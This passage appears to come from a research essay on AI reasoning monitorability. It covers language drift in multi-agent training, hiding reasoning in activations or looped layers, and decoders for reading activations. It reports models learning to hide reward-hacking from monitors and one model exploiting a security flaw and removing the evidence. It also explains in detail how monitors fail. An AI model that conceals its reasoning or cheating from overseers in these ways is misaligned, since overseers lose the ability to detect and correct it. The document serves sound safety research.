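2. Agent B gets only that message and translates it into German.
3. B trains to give the correct German caption a higher probability.
4. A's reward is the logarithm of the probability that B gives to the correct German caption.

The reward depends only on the German. Each photograph also has an English caption, which the researchers kept out of this training and used to score A's messages. They limited each message to the length of the French caption, because otherwise A tended to repeat the same word over and over.

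After training, A translated a French caption about a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B turned this into the correct German. In 35 captions where the human English had "child", this version of A wrote "punk" 15 times. No training text had linked the two words, so the agents must have developed the new meaning while practising together. Lee and colleagues could spot the change because they had the right English to compare. Someone who saw only the message would have taken "punk" in its ordinary sense.

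They tried two additions to A's reward. The first was a fluency constraint, based on how probable a separate language model finds the English. The second was image grounding, based on how well a separate program can match the English to the photograph:

reward = ln P(German caption | English) + β × ln P(English) + γ × ln P(photograph | English)

β and γ set the weights of the two additions. These are the BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the versions that trained A by reward:

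| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before practising together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only B learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With fluency constraint | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| With both | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With no constraint, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Most of the recovery in English came from the fluency constraint. Grounding then added about another point, or two when the fluency model had learned from encyclopedia articles instead of captions. Scores varied about that much between runs, but grounding helped with all four fluency models tested, so the improvement is probably real.

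The fluency constraint mainly improved the grammar. When the human English contained the word "to", the unconstrained agent produced it 22 percent of the time, and the fluency constraint raised this to 55 percent. For nouns, the figure rose only from 38 to 39 percent. Adding the photographs raised the figure for nouns to 43 percent and for verbs from 18 to 26 percent. The agent with only the fluency constraint wrote slightly more probable English than the agent with both constraints, but its English was further from the correct translation.

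Both constraints also improved the German, although they limited what A could write. Lee and colleagues think the constraints narrowed the search to more useful languages. B had already learned English, so a private code had to be enough better than English to justify learning it. Keeping a language readable therefore doesn't always reduce performance, at least for agents as weak as these.

### Three kinds of drift

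"Language drift" covers several changes, and a test for one can miss the others. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds. Structural drift makes text ungrammatical. Semantic drift changes what the words mean. In pragmatic drift, the agents understand each other, but people take the message to mean something else.

One study used a referential game in which a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, about characters called Mike and Jenny, and a listener had to pick the right one. The speaker started as a captioning network and was then trained on whether the listener chose correctly. Usually the listener learned alongside it. The researchers later replaced the listener with people, who would be right half the time by guessing.

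| Speaker | Partner right | People right | Fluency | Fit with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% | | |
| Wrote captions, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% | −442 | −280 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | −18.1 | −19.7 |
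| Reward for choosing among its own captions | 83% | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

Fluency is the message's log probability under an ordinary language model, and the last column gives its log probability under a model that is also given the picture. Numbers closer to zero are better.

The fluency score detects structural drift. The speaker with no penalty wrote messages like "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times, and scored −442, partly because each added word lowers the score. But the score can't detect semantic drift, such as another speaker writing "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. Noticing that error requires seeing the picture. Counting the words a message shares with human captions of the scene also helps, if someone has written captions.

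Lazaridou and colleagues measure pragmatic drift by subtracting people's success from the partner network's. This requires human players and doesn't show which messages have changed. It can also understate the drift, because people are better than these networks at interpreting pictures. A gap of zero might mean that the message has kept its meaning, or that people missed some of the meaning but made up for it by interpreting the pictures better.

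The penalty for drifting from the starting model restored the fluency score almost completely. People's success rate rose only from 62 to 69 percent, still below the 78 percent that the captioning network had reached before any training with reward. Judged by fluency alone, the problem would have seemed nearly solved, even though reward had made the speaker harder to understand.

### A hat that meant something else

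Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the first two kinds of drift altogether. They allowed the speaker only to choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore good English and true. They varied how much of the two networks could learn from the reward:

| What learned from the reward | Partner right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
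| Also how the speaker sees pictures | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener sees pictures | 96% | 88% |

When the two agents could adapt to each other more, they did better together, but people did worse with the same speaker. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one it meant. The speaker's partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence might have come to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the target picture had darker pixels.

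A translator could put "Mike has a hat" into perfect French and still miss what the message conveyed to the partner agent. The scores for fluency and for matching the message to the picture would both be excellent, so neither would reveal the problem. Paraphrasing might not reveal it either. If the partner was responding to the mere mention of a hat, "Mike is wearing a hat" would work just as well.

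The drop for people was only four points, and these pairs could use ordinary English most of the time. Still, the result directly shows that training can give fluent, true sentences a private use. If the sentence "I should check the tests" acquired a private use in a reasoning trace, the trace would still look normal.

Two changes helped. One was to freeze the captioning network, have it write 20 candidates, and use the reward only to train the choice among them. With the best version, people succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the captioning network. The other was to train against a frozen listener, as in the negotiation study. This raised people's success from 69 to 75 percent for the speaker with the penalty.

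A speaker that chooses among candidates can never write anything its starting network wouldn't. This limit is acceptable for describing a tent, but a reasoning model searching for a new proof may need a line of thought that would not turn up in 20 samples, or even in 20 million.

### Students of a drifting teacher

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) let the language drift for a while, then have a less drifted agent learn from the result. The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A child hears only a sample of the language, so regular patterns survive better than irregular ones.

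The procedure begins with a sender and a receiver that have learned a human language. It then repeats these steps:

1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers on the task by reward.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for the training examples.
4. Train the student sender briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Train the student receiver to understand the new student sender.

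The students then become the starting point for the next round. In each round of the French–English–German game, the teachers trained on reward for 4,000 steps, but the students imitated them for only 200. That gives the students time to learn what the teachers do consistently, but they should miss most of the teachers' quirks.

The results below are from a slight variant of that game in which the agents learn from the German score by a more direct method than trial and error. The last column shows how often a program could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20. The middle rows are for agents that learned from reward while continuing to practice on the original human translations, as in the negotiation study.

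| Training | English | German | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practising together | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Reward with a little human text | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Reward with equal weight on human text | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Reward with mostly human text | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept the English at its starting level. But giving human text equal weight scored within a point of that on German, with slightly better English. The main advantage of seeded iterated learning is that it doesn't need the human text again after the start.

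There is some evidence that the teacher-student cycle works for the intended reason. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's, so imitation filtered something out. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with reward alone, the English soon collapsed, so the cycle had been holding back a pressure to drift that was there all along.

The method had trouble with rare words. Given a French caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the final agent wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". When 22 people compared messages in pairs, they clearly preferred seeded iterated learning to reward alone, but showed no clear preference between it and either the starting agents or mixing in human text. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports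 that training with human text mixed in can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning makes agents worse at predicting real human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

Companies already do something similar when they train a new reasoning model on an older one's traces, as Anthropic did with its later models. But this kind of filter removes rare oddities, and o3's odd words are common, so the filtering would have to start before such words had spread.

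### The same remedies in reasoning models

The remedy that carries over most directly to reasoning traces is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the current model and a reference copy from the reward. If the current model gives an odd word a probability of nearly 1 and the reference gives it one in a million, that word adds about 13.8 to the penalty before weighting. With a weight of 0.001, it lowers the reward by 0.014, while a right answer earns 1. A habit that improves the chance of a right answer by even two percentage points would therefore still raise the expected reward.

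A larger weight on the penalty would suppress the odd words but also hold back new reasoning, because the penalty applies to new ideas as well as strange phrases. No weight would reliably stop a familiar phrase from acquiring a private meaning, because a sentence like "Mike has a hat" is just as probable whichever hat it refers to.

The choice of reference matters too. Lu and colleagues tried penalising divergence from a language model trained on captions, and got worse English and German than with no penalty at all. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards variety, because

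KL(agent ‖ reference) = −(entropy of the agent's messages) − (average log-probability of those messages under the reference)

An agent can therefore reduce the penalty by writing more varied messages, even if they are no better as English. Rewarding only the second term worked better than no constraint, though the language still drifted more than it did with seeded iterated learning.

DeepSeek took a narrower approach with R1 after seeing R1-Zero mix languages. It added a language-consistency reward to the reward for a correct answer:

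language-consistency reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

This made the traces more readable, though with a slight loss in performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the loss in support of their theorem that a cap on drift limits the reachable reward. But in the translation game, pressure toward English improved performance. One difference may be that agent A wrote for a partner that already knew English, while a reasoning model mostly writes for itself. Most developers would presumably accept such a small loss for traces that people can read.

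The reward only measures which language the words belong to. "Marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage" would get the maximum score because every word is English. The reward was a sensible answer to R1-Zero's problem, but it doesn't prevent drift in general because it doesn't check grammar or meaning.

There are no photographs to ground a reasoning trace, but a developer could still use a frozen partner. A fixed older model would finish some of the traces, and the model being trained would get extra reward when the older model reached the right answer. Using a word like "punk" in a new sense could lose that reward, because the older model would still read it in the ordinary sense. But a trace could contain enough for the older model to solve the task and still leave out a plan to cheat.

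### Readable text that tells the monitor less

The main objection to all this pressure is that it may produce traces that read well and reveal less. A small case appears in the translation game. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the unconstrained agent wrote a garbled message that included "black". With the fluency constraint, the agent wrote a nearly normal sentence about an old man in a jacket, but the colour had gone. The German left it out as well. (One example proves little, and the fluency constraint improved the German on average.)

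The danger is greater when the pressure is on what the trace reveals, as when Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor and it learned to hide its cheating. Google came across a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn reward without properly doing the task, also reached the model's written reasoning.

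*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on a small run, separate from any model Google released. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

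The signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions meanwhile increased by 26 percent. If that is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, much less than the 61 percent fall in shortcut-related terms. Perhaps the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but more briefly or in vaguer words. A monitor that searched for the usual terms would have shown a decline even though the problem was getting worse.

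The quoted figures don't show whether the penalty also caused the 26 percent increase, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. Nor do they show whether the model stopped writing about the unmentioned shortcuts or began to describe them in words that Google's check didn't detect, which would be semantic drift. Penalising a word is an obvious way to make a model use another, so pressure on the content of a trace could create the private vocabulary that pressure toward plain English is meant to prevent.

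A penalty for drifting from the starting model could favour concealment, even though it contains no rule about what a trace should mention. Suppose that the starting model, when asked to fix a bug, writes an open plan to cheat and carries it out once in 100,000 attempts. Once in 1,000 attempts, it writes an innocent trace and cheats anyway. Both kinds of attempt earn the same reward. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, attempts with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. The trained model will therefore cheat silently 100 times for every time it discloses its plan, however common cheating becomes. If the starting model usually disclosed its cheating, the same penalty would help preserve the disclosures. A developer would have to measure how often the starting model discloses its cheating to know whether the penalty favours concealment.

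## Reading hidden vectors when reasoning is not written down

The robot cars that Andreas and colleagues studied sent each other lists of 64 numbers. A language model also works in lists of numbers, called activations, which are usually thousands of numbers long, and it turns one into a word only at the end of each step. If a model does more of its reasoning in its activations and less in its trace, even a perfect translation of the trace will miss that reasoning, and a monitor needs some way to read the activations.

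### Ways to reason without writing

Korbak and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has to write text to carry out a long chain of dependent steps. Without writing, it is limited to the steps it can complete in one pass through its layers. More layers allow more steps, and so does better use of the existing ones.

Some research models reason without writing anything down. They feed the vector from their last layer back in as the next input instead of a word, and a vector can hold much more than one word. They can continue this way for many steps and leave no text for a monitor to read.

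A looped transformer sends each token's vector through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as 64 layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that the looping ends at every token, so the hidden computation doesn't build up without limit over the whole trace. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 in tests. But Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses only two, and some smaller designs become unpredictable when they run more loops than in training.

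### How much models can do without a trace

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues gave models questions to answer without any written reasoning. They then estimated how long a person would need for the questions that a model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

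*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports measurements by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), the institute found that, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result for earlier models was about six minutes.

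An increase from six minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. The minutes describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long Astra took. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when given the chance, but a monitor can no longer count on that for problems this hard.

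*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined what affects how well models do without a written trace and how well they control what they put in one. Models did better without a trace if their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architecture changes also helped. RL and training on text written by other models instead gave models more control over their traces. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but it concludes that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

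draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. This link is awkward for anyone who wants to keep reasoning in text. A company can decide not to loop its layers, but lowering perplexity is the main purpose of training a base model.

### The dispute over Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He and other OpenAI researchers said that the company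 had limited the looping and that the report had caused undue alarm (Fortune, 2026).

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long tasks. But outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. A factor of two in depth may also matter more than it seems. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without a trace. If loops worked as well as new layers, doubling the depth would make that length about six times as great. Loops probably work less well, since they reuse the same weights, and the estimate comes from experiments with several confounders.

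It isn't clear whether looping made Astra so much better at working silently. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the change to greater general capability and says recurrent depth didn't cause it. Raschka points out that looping doesn't suppress the written trace, and that making a model larger also lets it do more computation before each word. OpenAI's November study supports this view for perplexity, but its finding about architecture means looping can't be ruled out in general.

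The critics' better argument is that a company might train a looped model with a few loops and raise the number later, whereas adding layers makes training slower and more expensive. Competitors might then do the same. The small loop counts in the largest published models suggest that adding loops may not be worthwhile, though few people outside the companies know how looping works at Astra's scale.

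People also disagree about how much computation a model should be able to do without writing anything down. Under one proposed definition, a model still relies mainly on text until it can carry out about 100,000 operations in sequence without writing. GPT-3 used about 400 per token, so it could have looped 250 times without writing and still qualified. Geoffrey Irving and others consider that threshold far too high.

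*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (Redwood Research, 2026) recommends that companies publish their models' opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that can happen out of sight. Outside evaluators would verify the figure, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the design. Companies could express it as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would give a ratio like Pachocki's a known baseline.

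### From a vector to a word

An early tool for reading activations is the logit lens. To predict the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the vector from its last layer with a stored vector for each token. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer. It needs no training, but it produces only a list of likely tokens. The list doesn't show how the tokens relate, so "user", "lie" and "believe" could reflect either a suspicion that the user is lying or a plan to lie to the user.

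Patchscopes, a method that Google researchers helped develop in 2024, gets the model to put a vector into words. The experimenter writes a prompt with a simple pattern, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →", and replaces the vector at "x" with the one they want to read. If the model can interpret it there, it continues the pattern with the word the vector stands for. The experimenter can also use a different prompt to get a short description instead. This also works without training, but the model has had no practice with transplanted vectors, and it will complete the pattern even if it can't interpret the vector.

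LatentQA trains a copy of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. For example, a developer gives the original a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate and records its activations. The copy receives those activations, but not the instruction, and learns to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" The developer knows the right answer because they wrote the instruction.

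Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracles learned from the LatentQA questions, from yes-or-no questions, and from guessing the words just before or after the point where an activation was recorded. To insert an activation, the program changes the vector at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, after the second layer:

new vector = *r* + |*r*| × *h* ÷ |*h*|

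Here *r* is the vector already at the placeholder, *h* is the activation, and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales *h* to the length of *r* before adding it, so that neither dominates the sum.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles could handle kinds of question they weren't trained on, and that they matched or beat specialised tools on tests of uncovering facts about a model. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the LatentQA data and the word-guessing task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and more training on text the model wrote itself.

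The older translators had less training data than is available for reading hidden vectors. For belief matching, Andreas and colleagues had to pay people to play hundreds of driving games. A developer with a language model can run it on any text and collect as many activations with known inputs as their computing budget allows.

But the known answers are mostly about the input. When a model is halfway through a proof, the developer knows which words it has read but not what it has worked out from them. A decoder trained on questions about the text may answer a question about the reasoning by describing what usually goes with such a text. This would be the same mistake the algorithm made when it paired "kitchen" with ovens.

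### Encoding a vector as English

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, can learn from activations without any known answers. They consist of two models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The reward depends on the angle between the original and the rebuilt vector:

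reward = −2 × (1 − cosine of the angle)

A perfect reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 1 and gets a reward of 0, while a similarity of 0.9 gets −0.2. The verbalizer is trained with the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

This is another guessing game, with an activation in place of the giraffe photograph. It is also a round-trip check like the one Levy and colleagues proposed, except that it starts and ends with a vector. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, not on the wording, so the translator itself could drift away from English.

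The two models do start in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both began as exact copies, so they are first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The verbalizer therefore learns to summarise text before training gives it any incentive to describe reasoning.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a readable description. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the vector. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and *s* the swap, then

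(R after undoing *s*) applied to (*s* after V) = R applied to V

The two swaps cancel, so every activation gets the same reconstruction as before. But a person who reads the description will be wrong about which of the two the conversation concerned.

Something similar has happened in practice, though not through a neat swap of words. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder off with implausible descriptions. It explained 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for the standard version. Yet judges found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent. (Even the standard figure is remarkably low.)

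Denamganaï tested for private meanings by giving one autoencoder's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never been trained with it. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did as well as the original, which suggests that the descriptions used words in their ordinary senses. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, so the autoencoder had apparently developed some conventions of its own.

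### Right conversation, wrong details

Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a monitor tell true statements from false ones. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a real conversation and eight false versions that changed one or two details. Another model read the autoencoder's description of an activation from that conversation and had to pick the true account.

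The true account may be easy to spot without any evidence, perhaps because the false ones sound odd. The experiment therefore included a floor, which is the score a monitor gets with evidence that belongs to a different conversation:

gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one. With a floor of 0.60, a score of 0.70 would be a gain of 25 percent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score of 1.

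| What the judge model read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder's description, Gemma | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Autoencoder's description, Qwen | 12% |
| Logit lens | at most 7% |

The monitors did much better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. The descriptions evidently get the topic right but get most of the details wrong or omit them. This might happen because the reconstructor never has to choose during training between an activation about trademarks and a very similar one about copyright, much as the sender with the giraffe photograph can be vague if the other photographs show fire hydrants.

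Decoders would be most useful for facts that aren't in the text, so Denamganaï also tested one such fact. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of an activation's numbers fitted to labelled examples, could find this information in the activations. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read any of the three decoders' text recovered little of this information.

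This result matters more than the low scores for details because it shows that the translators left out information that a simple weighted sum could find. A probe can't replace the translators, though, because it can detect only what its labels describe.

### What longer training did

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report more encouraging results with Qwen3-8B. They took blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked the model to work out the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. The model did better with descriptions of four to eight of its activations than with the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

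The advantage may not last as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen on these questions from the text alone, which left less for a decoder to add. And because the verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen, some of the inference may happen in the copy, not the original.

In one test, Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and the autoencoder described the last activation before the answer. A judge model then checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". But Qwen may have used a different technique. The autoencoder might recognise the type of problem from the activation and name the standard textbook method for it.

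Scores on this test improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced useful information with details that helped reconstruction more. In the extreme case, it could repeat verbatim the text that produced the activation, which would greatly help the reconstructor but give an auditor no new information.

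Scores on their own test of hints also stopped improving after about a fifth of the training. They think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï used a probe to find such information in two other models, in a different test, so the problem may be the descriptions instead. Fitting a probe to Qwen3-8B's activations in the first test would help settle which explanation is right.

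Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model rewarded statements that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

The correction had a drawback, which was that descriptions mentioned planted concepts less often. The experimenters tested this with 58 concepts, adding a vector for each one to the model's activations and checking whether the description mentioned it. Planted concepts, like unwritten plans to cheat, aren't in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the text may well omit them.

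Planting a concept is still one of the best controls, because the experimenters know what they added. It avoids the main weakness of the mathematics test, since a decoder can't guess the planted concept from the problem.

Anthropic already uses autoencoders to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Checking this would require an experiment, such as changing what the model believes about how its work will be graded. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and here the model's actions provide some support.

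Running a decoder on every token of a long transcript takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made it easier to detect that Qwen was inventing a record, as long as the stretch didn't extend beyond the invented text. But it made a secret word harder to find, because signs of the word were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. A monitor that uses averages would therefore be more likely to catch a sustained deception than a brief thought about deceiving.

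### Reading a model between loops

Looped models may be easier to decode than you would expect from their design. If a model trains with a varying number of loops, it must be able to produce a word after any of them. The ordinary output step can then turn the vector from each loop into a word, and a company could record those words for the monitor without showing them to the model.

A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* tried turning the intermediate states of Ouro-2.6B, a small public model, into words after each loop. For more than 95 percent of tokens, every loop gave the same word. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens where the word changed, but many of those changes were only in phrasing, and seeing that a word changed doesn't explain why. Another commenter, who had worked with Huginn, also found that the intermediate states could be turned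 into words, but thought them much less useful than a written trace because each state gives only one token.

Models that feed vectors back are harder to read. Their design doesn't require each vector to correspond to a word, so putting one through the output step may produce nonsense. A developer could train an oracle on such a model, but would know only the question and the final answer, not the steps between. An ordinary model's activations come with a written trace that a decoder can learn from. If Astra trained with a fixed number of loops, the output step might not be able to decode its intermediate vectors either, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the design to tell.

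### Whether a decoder survives reinforcement learning

A decoder learns what a model's activations mean at one point in training. Further training can change those meanings, just as it changed what "watchers" meant in o3's traces. This representational drift could cause a monitor that uses the old decoder to misread the activations.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides the closest evidence, finding that autoencoders trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in reconstruction. Light fine-tuning changes a model much less than the long RL runs behind current reasoning models, so this is weak evidence about whether an autoencoder would still work after such a run.

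Reconstruction is also the wrong measure for this purpose. Suppose a direction in the activations stands for users before RL and for graders afterwards. The old pair would still translate it as "users" and back without loss, so the reconstruction score would be perfect even though the description was wrong.

Training a new decoder after RL would avoid relying on one trained before it, but the new decoder still needs English descriptions to learn from. If training starts with Claude's summaries of drifted traces, those summaries will contain guesses about what phrases like "disclaim illusions" mean, and the decoder will learn the guesses. If it starts with summaries of ordinary web pages, as in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the summaries will be sound, but the decoder won't be trained on the kind of text it is supposed to explain.

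Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, describes methods that read a model's internals as a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. If RL produces many such concepts, an English description of them will be at best a rough approximation, and retraining the decoder won't fix that.

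A developer could measure the drift by saving copies of a model at intervals during RL. Each copy would work on coding projects where the developer knows whether incorrect code can easily pass the tests, and the original decoder would try to predict this from the copy's activations. If its accuracy fell, the decoder might be out of date, or the model might have stopped representing how good the tests were. The developer could distinguish these explanations by training a new probe on each copy's activations. If the probe could still predict test quality and the decoder couldn't, the decoder would need replacing.
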